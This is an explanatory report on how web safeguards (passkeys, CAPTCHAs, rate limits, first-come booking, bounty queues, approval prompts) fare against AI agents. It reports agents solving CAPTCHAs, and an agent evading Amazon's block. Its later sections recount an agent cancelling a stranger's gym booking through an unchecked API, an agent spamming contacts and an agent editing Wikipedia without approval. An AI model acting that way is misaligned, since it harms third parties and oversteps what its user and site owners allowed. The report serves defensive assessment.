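| Push prompt with number matching | Holds against fatigue; fails if the user gives the number away | Shifts the burden, with more work per prompt |
| Passkey on a phone or computer | Holds | Holds if only the user can unlock it |
| Security key with touch | Holds | Holds |

The last column's entries for prompts assume that the agent can't operate the phone. Passkeys and security keys keep outsiders out only if the service protects enrolment and account recovery equally well, since an attacker will otherwise register a new key or call the help desk. With those protections, they deserve to be counted among the best safeguards against attacks, as Microsoft (2026) counts phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys in its latest Digital Defense Report.

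In the remaining situation, an organisation's own agent makes a mistake, and every method in the table fails because the agent already has a valid session when it orders, say, 4,000 chairs instead of 40. A sign-in method can help only if the service asks for it again before a particular action, for example by requiring a touch on the security key before any payment above a certain amount. NIST's definition of intent covers these repeated requests as well as the first. The touch would show that a person was present when the payment went through, but not that she had read the amount. She probably will read it if the request comes twice a day, but at two hundred requests a day approval fatigue sets in, and she is in much the same position as the contractor at Uber.

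## Tests meant to tell people from programs

Sign-in checks can't protect a page that strangers are supposed to use, such as a registration form, a comment box or a search page. The owner of such a page wants to know that the visitor is a person, whoever she is, because a program could submit the form ten thousand times. The usual test is the CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". To continue, the visitor has to solve a small puzzle, such as copying distorted letters or picking out the squares that contain a traffic light. More than 10 million commercial websites use CAPTCHAs, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*.

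### From puzzles to background scoring

A CAPTCHA assumes that people can solve the puzzle and programs can't, and that a visitor who solves it will go on to behave like a person. The puzzle takes only a few seconds, so it protects a registration form mainly because people who get past it soon tire of registering. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) says website designers have assumed that a visitor is one individual, moves at human speed, wants the content for herself and is accountable for what she does.

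Tests that rely on what computers can't yet do were always likely to stop working. As programs learned to read distorted text and recognise pictures, designers turned to puzzles that involve reasoning, clicking and dragging, and to checks on the visitor's behaviour. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) describe this progression in *HLL* and note that many systems now check mouse or touch movements as well as the answer.

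Many websites also score visitors in the background. The website, or a company it hires, collects signals such as the type of browser, the network address, cookies from earlier visits, the age of the account and the timing of clicks, and uses them to estimate how likely the visitor is to be an abusive program. A visitor with a good score may never see a puzzle, one with a doubtful score gets a puzzle, and one with a very bad score may be turned away.

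Background scoring makes bulk abuse harder, since a thousand new accounts from one address look suspicious even if they solve every puzzle. But it works less well for telling a customer from her agent. An agent that runs in the customer's own browser shares her cookies, network address and account history, so most of the score is based on her. An agent that runs on a company's servers has none of these and may look like an attacker, even if the customer sent it.

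### How often AI models pass

Wang and colleagues gave 378 puzzles of 18 types to seven models that can interpret images, counting GPT-5.1 twice because they ran it with and without its reasoning mode. On average the models solved 42.3% of the puzzles at the first attempt, and the best, GPT-5, solved 59.4%. They averaged above 40% on eleven types, most of which involve recognising or matching things in a picture, and below 20% on six types, which involve tasks such as adding up dice, placing a dot precisely or clicking on icons in a given order.

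A 40% pass rate sounds low, but websites usually let a visitor try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing within three attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)³.

A model that passes a test on 40% of attempts has a 78% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts, so a model that fails more often than it succeeds can still usually get through. The chance is 94% if it passes 60% of attempts and 27% if it passes 10%. At 10%, a program with unlimited attempts needs ten on average.

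Wang and colleagues also tried to strengthen an easy type of puzzle, which involves picking out an animal, by changing it to require precise placement and counting. The success rate of leading models fell from over 95% to 0%. This defense depends on models staying bad at placement and counting, and a website that adopted the new puzzle would have to make sure its customers could still solve it.

Song and colleagues tested newer models in a more realistic setting. Their benchmark has ten families of puzzles on simulated web pages, where an AI agent must find the puzzle, click or drag, and submit an answer. They ran eight agents on clean pages, on pages cluttered with irrelevant or deceptive content, and on harder versions of some puzzles. They also ran a version that accepts a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags are consistent with solving the puzzle on the page. The table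 gives the success rates of the three agents that did best on clean pages.

| Agent | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles (five families) | Answer and interaction checked (eight families) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

The eight agents averaged about 47% on clean pages, not far from the 42.3% that Wang and colleagues found, but individual results ran from 9.4% to 90.0%. The average isn't much use to an assessor, because an abuser can choose the best agent. Four agents copied every distorted text correctly, so a website that still relies on distorted text has very little protection against them.

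The results also suggest that puzzles that are hard for one generation of models may not stay hard. GPT-5 solved between 10% and 25% of the icon-ordering puzzles in the earlier study, depending on how the researchers set the task, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 55.5% of those in the later one. The two studies used different sets of puzzles, so these figures don't measure progress directly, but they are a reason to doubt that a redesigned puzzle will stay hard for years.

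Checking the interaction made a bigger difference than making the puzzle harder. On the same eight families, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 88.0% to 23.8% when the check was added. But the best agent still passed 45% of the time, which would give it an 83% chance of passing within three attempts if the attempts were independent. The check is also simplified, and Song and colleagues don't claim that it reproduces the bot detection real websites use.

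Neither study used a live website, so neither shows how often background scoring would have stopped the agent before it reached the puzzle. Developers have released stronger models since both tests, so an assessor should treat the best pass rates as a minimum for what an abuser's agent can do with the same puzzles today.

### The price of a pass

Abusers can pay businesses known as CAPTCHA farms, which existed long before language models could interpret a picture, to have people solve these puzzles. The abuser's program fills in the form, and a paid worker elsewhere supplies the answer.

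Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements of these services for comparison. The workers got about 80–90% of puzzles right at the first attempt, took between a few seconds and a few tens of seconds, and cost 0.5 to 2 US cents per puzzle. If customers also pay for wrong answers, a correct one costs between

0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.6 cents and 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 cents.

A thousand passes would then cost about $6 to $25.

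AI was not obviously cheaper than human workers. Wang and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 cost less than 10 cents per solved puzzle on the easier types, and ten to a hundred times as much on the six hard ones. Some farms have started combining models with human workers, so they can use whichever is cheaper for each puzzle.

CAPTCHAs have therefore always made abuse more expensive, but they have never done much to stop someone willing to pay. Better puzzles can't change this, because ordinary customers must be able to solve them, which means paid workers can too. The redesigned animal puzzle might stop every model in the study, but an abuser could still pay a person a few cents to solve it.

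AI agents may lower this price, and they also make solving more convenient. An abuser who hires workers has to find a service and connect a program to it, whereas an agent that can solve the puzzle itself may do so in the middle of an ordinary task.

### When the test stops the wrong visitor

Suppose a woman who has trouble using a mouse asks an agent to book a dental appointment. If the agent fails the CAPTCHA on the dentist's website, the test has correctly identified a program, but the dentist has lost a customer. The website can't make an exception for her because a CAPTCHA only gives evidence about whether the visitor is a person, not about whether a person sent it or what the visit is for.

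When site owners respond to better agents by making puzzles harder, they also make more work for people. A 15-second puzzle shown to a million customers takes up about 4,200 hours of their time. The harder versions that Song and colleagues used had tighter margins for error and more confusing wrong options, and both changes are likely to make the puzzles more difficult for people with poor eyesight or an unsteady hand.

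Blocking programs altogether removes the need for puzzles but shuts out more of the permitted agents. Bandara and colleagues report that Cloudflare, whose network carries over 16% of internet traffic, moved in July 2025 to block AI crawlers unless they had explicit permission. Crawlers collect pages in bulk for AI companies, and the objection to them is partly financial. By mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler was fetching 73,000 pages for every human visitor it sent back. An agent that books one appointment for one patient doesn't collect pages in bulk, but a website that can't tell it from a crawler may block both.

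### Letting agents identify themselves

Agents could instead declare what they are. Bandara and colleagues propose that agents send standard headers, which are short lines of information attached to each page request. The headers would name the agent, the person it represents and what it intends to do. The website could then limit how much the agent does instead of blocking it. They argue that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person, with equivalent obligations. The proposal includes no trial showing that websites or agent developers would cooperate.

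A plain header is easy to fake because any program can send any text. A signed declaration deals with this much as a passkey does, except that the keys belong to the company that runs the agent and the agent signs every request. If the signature also covers the time and the address of the page, somebody who copies it can't use it later or on another page.

A valid signature shows that the request came from software holding that company's key. It doesn't prove that the customer approved this purchase or that the agent hasn't picked up a stranger's instructions from a web page, so the website still needs limits on what a declared agent can do. Common standards are also unsettled. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

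### Amazon and Perplexity

A dispute over a shopping agent shows why a company might not want its agent to declare itself. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon objected that the assistant did not identify itself. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written on Amazon's behalf and dated 31 October 2025, accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued in November.

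In March 2026 a district court granted a temporary injunction against Perplexity while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the judge found "strong evidence" of a breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and of its Californian equivalent. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case. Perplexity said Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising and upselling.

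On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The customer's computer then communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the agent's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing.

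The ruling assesses only Amazon's likely success under the two anti-hacking laws, on the evidence so far, and doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites. The court left open claims based on a website's terms of service. It also said the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose company communicates directly with the website's servers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court turned down a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place.

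Amazon then relied more on contract law and on blocking. In an amended complaint of 21 September, it accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and showing its users a popup about unauthorised agents. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, places the block in a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon had also complained that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, so blocks of this kind may not all be security measures.

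The Muse block suggests that a website can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't declare itself, but it may not be able to do so for long. Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that evaded it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

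The main objection to declarations is that an abuser can leave the label off and present her agent as an ordinary customer. A signature prevents her from impersonating a well-known company's agent, but she doesn't have to sign anything. Even a legitimate company has little reason to declare its agent if the website will then turn the agent away.

Declarations can still be useful if the website offers something in return, such as a higher limit or a page without puzzles. Honest agents then have a reason to sign, and the owner can set rules for them without guessing. Unsigned visitors go through the same checks as before, which have to work even if some of them are undeclared agents.

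### What to check

An assessor who finds a CAPTCHA should start with what it guards and what one pass is worth to an abuser. Suppose a shop gives a $5 voucher to each new account. If a pass costs 2.5 cents, an abuser makes more than $4.97 per account. The CAPTCHA fails here with or without AI, because no puzzle that customers would tolerate could remove that profit. On a small blog, a spam comment might earn the spammer a tenth of a cent on average. That is less than the cost of a pass, so the CAPTCHA will deter spam until solving becomes much cheaper.

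The value of a pass also depends on how much it allows. Suppose an airline shows a CAPTCHA once and then lets the visitor search for fares all day. Few people would run more than fifty searches, but an agent could run 10,000. At 2 cents a pass, each of the agent's searches would cost 0.0002 cents. If the airline required a new pass after every fifty searches, the price would rise to 0.04 cents, two hundred times as much, and most customers would never notice. The verdict here is "holds if reset", provided that a search is worth less than 0.04 cents to the abuser. Requiring more passes won't be enough where a single pass can be worth a great deal, as with tickets for a popular concert.

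The assessor also needs to know which controls would still limit abuse if every visitor passed the test. On a sign-in page that follows NIST's rules, the cap of 100 failed attempts per account would remain, so the CAPTCHA is only an extra safeguard. The shop with the vouchers might allow only one voucher per payment card, which would limit an abuser with a thousand accounts and one card. A website with no other controls has been relying on the price of passing the test and on visitors getting bored.

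## Rate limits, first-come booking and submission queues

Websites also have to limit how much each visitor takes once they are let in. Some set an explicit limit, while others rely on the effort that each request takes. Concert tickets go to whoever reaches the page first, places in a popular exercise class go to the members who remember to book at midnight, and a software project can read every bug report because each one takes somebody an afternoon to write. An AI agent can do all of these tasks without that effort from a person.

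### How a rate limit works

A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given time, such as 60 requests a minute. Whoever sets one has to decide what to count, whose actions to add together and how long the period should be.

Page requests are the easiest thing to count, but they may be a poor measure of what the owner wants to protect. An agent might load forty pages to book one table, or export ten thousand customer records with a single request. A limit on requests would slow the booking but not the export. Counting tables booked or records exported avoids this problem.

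The owner can count actions by account, payment card or network address. Addresses are useful when visitors have no account, but a whole office may share one. Many agents may also share an address if one company runs them all from its own servers, and a limit per address would then apply to a thousand customers as if they were one visitor.

The simplest way to measure the period is to restart the count at fixed times. A limit of 60 a minute that resets on the minute allows 60 requests just before ten o'clock and another 60 just after, so the server may have to handle 120 in two seconds. People clicking by hand would never expose this weakness. Counting over the most recent 60 seconds removes it. Many services instead give each account an allowance that refills steadily. If the allowance holds *b* actions and refills at *r* a minute, the most an account can do in *t* minutes is

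*b* + *rt*.

With *b* = 20 and *r* = 2, the limit allows 40 actions in ten minutes and 2,900 in a day. A customer can work quickly for a few minutes when she needs to, but will never come near the daily figure.

A per-account limit set just above what a person could do can slow down a legitimate customer's agent without stopping an abuser who has many accounts. Suppose a hotel website allows 30 searches a minute per account, because hardly anyone can manage more than ten. A customer's agent that needs to compare 300 combinations of dates and rooms has to spread the searches over ten minutes. An abuser with 1,000 accounts can run 5,000 searches a minute by making five from each account, a sixth of the limit.

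An abuser's total is the number of accounts multiplied by the rate per account, and the limit restrains only the rate. Lowering it from 30 to six would make the honest customer's agent wait 50 minutes but wouldn't affect the abuser, who can add accounts. The owner would do better to make extra accounts hard to get, cap the total for accounts that seem to belong together, and give agents that identify themselves a separate, higher limit. The verdict is "holds if reset", but the reset has to include measures like these as well as a new rate.

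Rate limits work better against an agent that makes a mistake, because it usually has only the account its owner gave it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes how Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent used as a personal assistant, access to his phone's messaging service. The agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. At a cap of 20 messages an hour, 500 messages would have taken 25 hours, and Boyd could have switched the agent off long before then.

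### Ticket brokers and their accounts

Concert tickets provide the longest public record of buyers getting around such limits. Popular artists often sell tickets for less than fans would pay, so a broker who gets many of them can resell them at a profit. Sellers therefore post a limit, often four or six tickets per buyer. In 2016 the US Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which bans circumventing the measures that enforce these limits or keep the order of purchase fair. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can bring cases under it.

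In the first case, in 2021, the FTC alleged that three New York brokers had used automated software to buy tens of thousands of tickets. The settlement set penalties of more than $31 million but required the brokers to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't pay the full amount.

In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland, alleging that it had evaded Ticketmaster's purchase limits. Ticketmaster, the largest US ticket seller, checked whether purchases came from verifiable accounts with different payment cards and network addresses, and sometimes sent a code to the buyer's phone. These checks work only if one buyer can't easily look like many. The FTC says the broker had thousands of accounts, some invented and some bought from other people, with enough cards, addresses and phone numbers to match.

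The table gives the FTC's figures for three concerts. The last column divides the tickets by the accounts.

| Broker and concert | Posted limit | Accounts | Tickets | Tickets per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Investment Group, Taylor Swift | 6 | 49 | 273 | 5.6 |
| Key Investment Group, Bruce Springsteen | 4 | 277 | 1,530 | 5.5 |
| Elite Events, Metallica | 6 | 75 | 277 | 3.7 |

For the Swift and Metallica concerts, the broker bought dozens of times as many tickets as a fan could, yet every account could have stayed within the limit. For Springsteen, the average of 5.5 tickets per account means that some accounts exceeded the four-ticket limit, so the seller wasn't reliably enforcing it even on single accounts.

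The accounts may also have bought tickets slowly. The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year and obtained more than 13,000 accounts in all. If it used every account equally, each bought about 29 tickets, or roughly seven purchases of four. Many keen concertgoers buy that many, so a limit on how fast each account could buy would not have caught the company. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026) gives a much lower total, "more than 107,265" tickets over 14 months, which would be about eight per account.

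These are still allegations. Key Investment Group asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland to dismiss the case, arguing that it doesn't use bots and that Ticketmaster encouraged its purchases. The court refused in April 2026. The operative text of the Act applies to "any person" and doesn't contain the word "bot", and the judge noted that people working together could do the same harm as software. Whether Ticketmaster condoned the purchases is a question of fact to be decided later in the case.

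According to the FTC, Elite Events, a broker in Georgia, employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets through hundreds of accounts. Sicurella (2026) reported in July, in *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*, that the company had agreed to pay $300,000 to settle the case. The Metallica figures come from MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Ticket Broker Over Bulk Buying Tactics*.

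The record therefore contains less evidence about fast software than the Act's name suggests. A broker with enough accounts could get past a per-buyer limit using either software or hired staff. AI agents could matter here mainly by replacing the staff, because an agent can handle an unfamiliar sales page as a hired buyer does, without being paid a wage.

The profit on each ticket may be small enough for that to make a difference. In October 2026 the FTC announced a case against another broker, REPS & Company (*FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics*, 2026). WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026), which names the Justice Department as the plaintiff, says the company allegedly bought more than 18 million tickets through thousands of accounts and made $120 million reselling them. If that sum is profit, the broker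 made less than $7 a ticket, and a control that added $7 to its cost per ticket would have eliminated the profit. According to WSOC-TV, the law also allows fines of up to $53,000 each time a broker exceeds a limit, though the earlier settlements suggest brokers pay far less.

### What the seller changed

A limit also depends on the seller wanting to enforce it. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, accusing the companies of tolerating brokers because they also collect fees on resold tickets. The complaint cites an internal review in which five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events, an average of 95 tickets per event. It also quotes an executive's email saying the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". The FTC says Ticketmaster rejected third-party identity verification in 2021 because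 it was "too effective".

Live Nation disputes the charges. A judge ruled that Ticketmaster must face the lawsuit, according to Houghton's *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (2026). The case was still open in late November, when Houghton published *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026).

A month after the FTC sued, Live Nation promised senators that Ticketmaster would limit each user to one account, according to TheWrap's *Ticketmaster Will Ban Users With Multiple Accounts in Bid to Stop Scalpers*. Cerys Davies of the *Los Angeles Times* adds that the company would cancel the extra accounts, require a unique taxpayer number for each reseller's account, and close TradeDesk, its software for managing resale tickets. By January 2026 the company was also using identity verification, according to Medill on the Hill's *Senators unite on need to solve unfair ticketing practices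 by automated bots* (2026).

These changes tie the limit to taxpayers, who are scarcer than accounts because a program can't create them by filling in a registration form. If the checks work, a broker with one taxpayer number gets one reseller account however many AI agents she runs. Elite Events' hundreds of buyers were real people, though, and each might still have passed an identity check.

### How websites count bots

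Live Nation told the same Senate hearing that it had blocked 566 million bots a day in the last quarter of 2025, according to Medill on the Hill. A website receives only requests and relies on background scoring to decide which are automated, so the figure probably counts blocked requests or attempts rather than separate programs. A program that sends one request a second makes 86,400 a day, so about 6,600 such programs could account for the whole figure.

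The total can also rise when blocking improves, because a program that is blocked a hundred times adds a hundred to it, while one that gets in at the first attempt adds nothing. Programs that the website mistakes for people aren't counted at all. Live Nation gave the number while defending itself. The number shows that the company blocks a great deal of traffic, but it doesn't measure how many tickets still went to brokers.

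Companies that carry traffic for many websites have a broader view, but their percentages need the same care. Suppose a hundred people each load ten pages of a website and one crawler loads a thousand. Bots then make up half of the traffic but about 1% of the visitors. Such statistics may also count an agent shopping in its owner's browser as a person, and a customer with unusual privacy settings as a bot. For an assessor, the share of tickets, bookings or accounts that went to suspected bots is more useful than the share of requests.

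### The Melbourne gym booking

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who runs an AI company in Melbourne, asked an agent to book him into a pilates class that was often full. The agent was OpenClaw running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Bird instructed it through WhatsApp. He had already used it for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings. ABC News in Australia reported the incident on 10 August, and the BBC followed the next day with *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026).

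The agent got Bird his class and then booked others months ahead, although members could normally book only a limited time in advance. According to Cyber Daily, this made Bird suspicious. He was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him up.

It replied that the API, the interface programs use to communicate with the booking system, had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". It said it had tested this on the person at the top of the waiting list and the cancellation had gone through, so Bird was now third. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which reprints the BBC report, says that Bird asked the agent to reverse the change, but it couldn't put the other customer back. Bird then had it write a security report and alert the gym's owners to the flaw.

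Bird had written in a blog post about the episode that the bot "was not malicious. It was helpful." He later deleted the post without explaining why, and he declined to talk to the BBC. He told ABC News that he had never intended to cancel anyone's place.

The account relies largely on Bird and what the agent told him, but a later test makes it more believable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the security company Aikido built a simulated gym with similar flaws and ran the same model in OpenClaw ten times. The agent got around the limit on advance bookings in nine runs and cancelled another fictional customer's reservation in two. Ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often it cancels reservations, since two out of ten is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 56%.

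### Human slowness or a missing check?

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a gym booking system whose server accepted dates outside the booking period, even though the app didn't offer them. The server also didn't check whether a reservation belonged to the person cancelling it.

The flaw was an ordinary missing permission check, and speed hardly mattered. Removing the other customer took one successful cancellation, which an agent sending one request a day could have managed. A rate limit wouldn't have helped, and neither would a CAPTCHA, since a person with some technical knowledge could have exploited the same flaw.

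Human limits may still explain why the gap had caused no known trouble. Few people who want a pilates class know how to examine a booking system's API, and few of those who do would bother for one place on a waiting list, even if it took them little effort. The agent had the skill to examine the system, and Bird only had to ask it for a class.

Making the booking system slower or more tedious to use would restore the old protection only for a while. The server should instead reject dates outside the booking period and check that the account cancelling a reservation is the one that owns it. Both checks work against any actor at any speed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* places the flaws in a gym software provider's system, so one repair might protect more than one gym.

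The Australian government's cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) advises online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly, because agents may find and exploit weaknesses quickly and at scale. It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review and approve their actions, especially when these may affect other people. Booking a class would have seemed low-risk to almost anyone, so the advice to individuals depends on their foreseeing what the agent might do.

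It's less clear who would be responsible for the lost place. The technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told ABC News that software can't be liable because it isn't a legal person (reported in The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*). Under a law like the BOTS Act, which applies to "any person", a court would have to look for the person or company behind the agent.

### When the fastest actor gets the place

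Even if the gym fixes both flaws, an agent can book the class the moment booking opens, while its owner is asleep. If 40 members want 12 places and 12 of those members have agents, the agents could take every place within a second. The other 28 members would find the class full each week, even though no one had broken a rule.

First-come booking has always favoured people who are quick and available at the right moment. It also favours those who care most, since they are the most likely to set an alarm. An agent can book without its user having to remember or wake up, so being first no longer shows how much someone wants the class. First-come booking stops being a fair way to share out places once some members have agents and others don't.

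According to Claims Journal (2025), billions of requests from fans, bots and resellers overwhelmed Ticketmaster's website during a 2022 ticket sale for Taylor Swift's tour, and the company cancelled the sale to the general public.

A ballot removes the advantage of speed. The gym accepts entries all day and then draws 12 names at random, so each of the 40 members has a 30% chance whether she enters at midnight or at noon. But a ballot is very sensitive to duplicate entries. If one member manages to enter ten times, there are 49 entries, and her chance of winning at least one place is

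1 − (37/49 × 36/48 × … × 28/40) ≈ 0.96.

The gym can easily limit each member to one ballot entry because it knows who its members are. A ticket seller with millions of anonymous customers needs some evidence that each entry comes from a different person, as it does when enforcing a purchase limit.

A ballot also takes almost no effort to enter, so people may enter for classes they don't much want. The gym could charge a small fee for not turning up. This would penalise members with unpredictable working hours or sick children, but an agent's owner would pay the same fee as anyone else.

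### Queues that were short because writing took work

The security report that Bird's agent wrote for the gym was presumably useful, since it described a real flaw. Many organisations invite such reports from strangers, and some pay for them through bug bounties. People used to have to study the software and write up what they found, which kept the number of reports down and discouraged those who had found nothing. A language model can write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist, and someone still has to check it.

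Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on a huge number of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that poor security reports, many written with AI, were wearing out the project's small security team. Only about one report in twenty in 2025 described a real vulnerability. The project continued to accept reports but stopped paying for them at the end of January 2026, to give people less reason to send speculative ones.

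Volunteers outside security have had the same experience. Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts, and anyone can propose a change to its code. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned down a bug fix from an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* quotes him describing "a surge in low quality contributions enabled by coding agents", which he said had accelerated since the release of OpenClaw. A blog post about Shambaugh appeared after the refusal, so reviewers who turn down an agent may also have to deal with posts about themselves.

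Shambaugh gives no count, but some simple arithmetic shows how a queue collapses. Suppose a team can examine 25 reports a week and receives 20. It keeps up, with a little time to spare. If the number rises to 200, the backlog grows by

200 − 25 = 175 a week.

After four weeks, 700 reports are waiting. If the team takes them in order, a report that arrives then will wait 28 weeks. If the flood then stops and the team goes back to receiving 20 reports a week, the backlog shrinks by only five a week and takes 140 weeks, or more than two and a half years, to clear.

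Genuine reports wait in the same queue as false ones. If one in twenty is real, as at curl, ten of the 200 that arrive each week describe real flaws, and a team that picks 25 at random will find one or two of them. The verdict here is "shifts the burden", because the effort has moved from the writer to the reader. More accurate agents wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If half of the 200 reports were correct, the team would have 100 real flaws to repair each week, and it couldn't discard them.

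### What can replace the effort

An organisation can restore some of the difficulty of submitting a report in other ways, but each one also keeps out some people whose reports it would want.

| Remedy | What it relies on | Who it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on reports per account | Extra accounts being hard to get | Experts who find many flaws at once |
| Refundable deposit | Most bad reports losing their deposit | People without money or a suitable payment card |
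| Reputation | A good record being slow to build | Newcomers |
| Automated triage | The filter recognising good reports | People who write unusual or clumsy reports |
| Approval in advance | Somebody having time to consider applications | Occasional contributors |
| No reward | Most bad reports coming from people who want money | Researchers who need to earn a living |

A per-account cap works well if a few accounts send most of the reports. If ten accounts send 190 of the 200 reports and ten others send one each, a cap of one report a week per account brings the total down to 20, which the team can manage. If 200 accounts send one each, the cap has no effect. The ticket cases show how quickly a determined actor can switch from a few accounts to many.

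A deposit is harder to get around because it applies to every report, whichever account sends it. Suppose a valid report earns a reward *B*, an invalid one loses a deposit *D*, and a share *p* of someone's reports are valid. Ignoring the cost of writing, her average gain per report is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

If the reward is $500 and one report in twenty is valid, a submitter who forfeits her deposit on each rejected report makes money as long as the deposit is below about $26. At $30 she loses an average of $3.50 per report, and sending more increases the loss. A careful researcher who is right half the time still makes an average of $235 per report. But she has to trust the organisation to judge her fairly, since by rejecting a valid report it keeps her $30 and saves the $500 reward. A neutral party could hold the deposits, or the organisation could keep them only when a report is plainly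 worthless.

Using reputation adds no burden for honest regulars and lets the team read submissions from the most reliable people first. It works less well if people can buy accounts with good records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland records an allegation that Key Investment Group bought hundreds of Ticketmaster accounts from people unconnected with the company, and accounts in a bounty programme could be sold too. A programme that accepts only people with a record will also never discover newcomers, so it needs to keep some places for them.

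Automated triage uses software, perhaps another language model, to read the reports first. Suppose it passes 90% of the real reports and 10% of the false ones. Of the 200 that arrive each week, it passes nine real and 19 false ones, 28 in total. The backlog then grows by three a week instead of 175, and a slightly stricter filter or a few more hours of work would stop the growth. However, the team would miss at least one real flaw a week. It can estimate this loss by checking a random sample of the rejected reports. It should keep doing so, because people can also use AI to write reports that get past the filter.

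Wikipedia requires advance approval for automated editing. An AI agent using the account TomWikiAssist made a number of edits before volunteers identified it in early March 2026. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the I'm Being Censored Playbook After Getting Banned* reports that they blocked it indefinitely for running unapproved bot scripts. A post on the agent's blog acknowledged that it hadn't applied for approval. Because of the rule, the editors had clear grounds for a block and didn't have to prove that each edit was bad. But they could enforce it only after somebody had noticed the agent, and they still spent a good deal of time discussing what to do.

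## Approval prompts and second-person sign-off

Wikipedia's editors approve a bot once, before it starts work. Many AI agents ask for approval far more often, stopping mid-task until somebody agrees to the next step. The person who gave the agent its task usually answers these prompts. Second-person sign-off is stricter because someone other than the person who started the action must agree.

### What an approval step adds

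An approval step adds a second judgement before an action takes effect. A clerk who can pay suppliers on her own may mistype an amount or steal money by paying herself. If a colleague has to agree to each payment, a mistake goes through only if both of them miss it, and the clerk can steal only by recruiting or deceiving the colleague. NIST calls this "dual authorization", or two-person control, in its control catalogue. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) quotes the catalogue's explanation that it reduces the risk from insiders. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second person in an emergency.

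The reviewer needs enough attention to consider each request, and an agent can easily send more requests than she has time to read. The system must also stop the agent from bypassing her, because even careful review can't prevent a payment if the agent's account can pay suppliers directly.

### Anthropic's tester study

The largest public test of a reviewer's attention is an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic cites the experiment in support of a change it made to Claude Code, its coding agent, in August 2026. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. For most subscribers, the default is now "auto mode", which replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block.

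A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study and gave them a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

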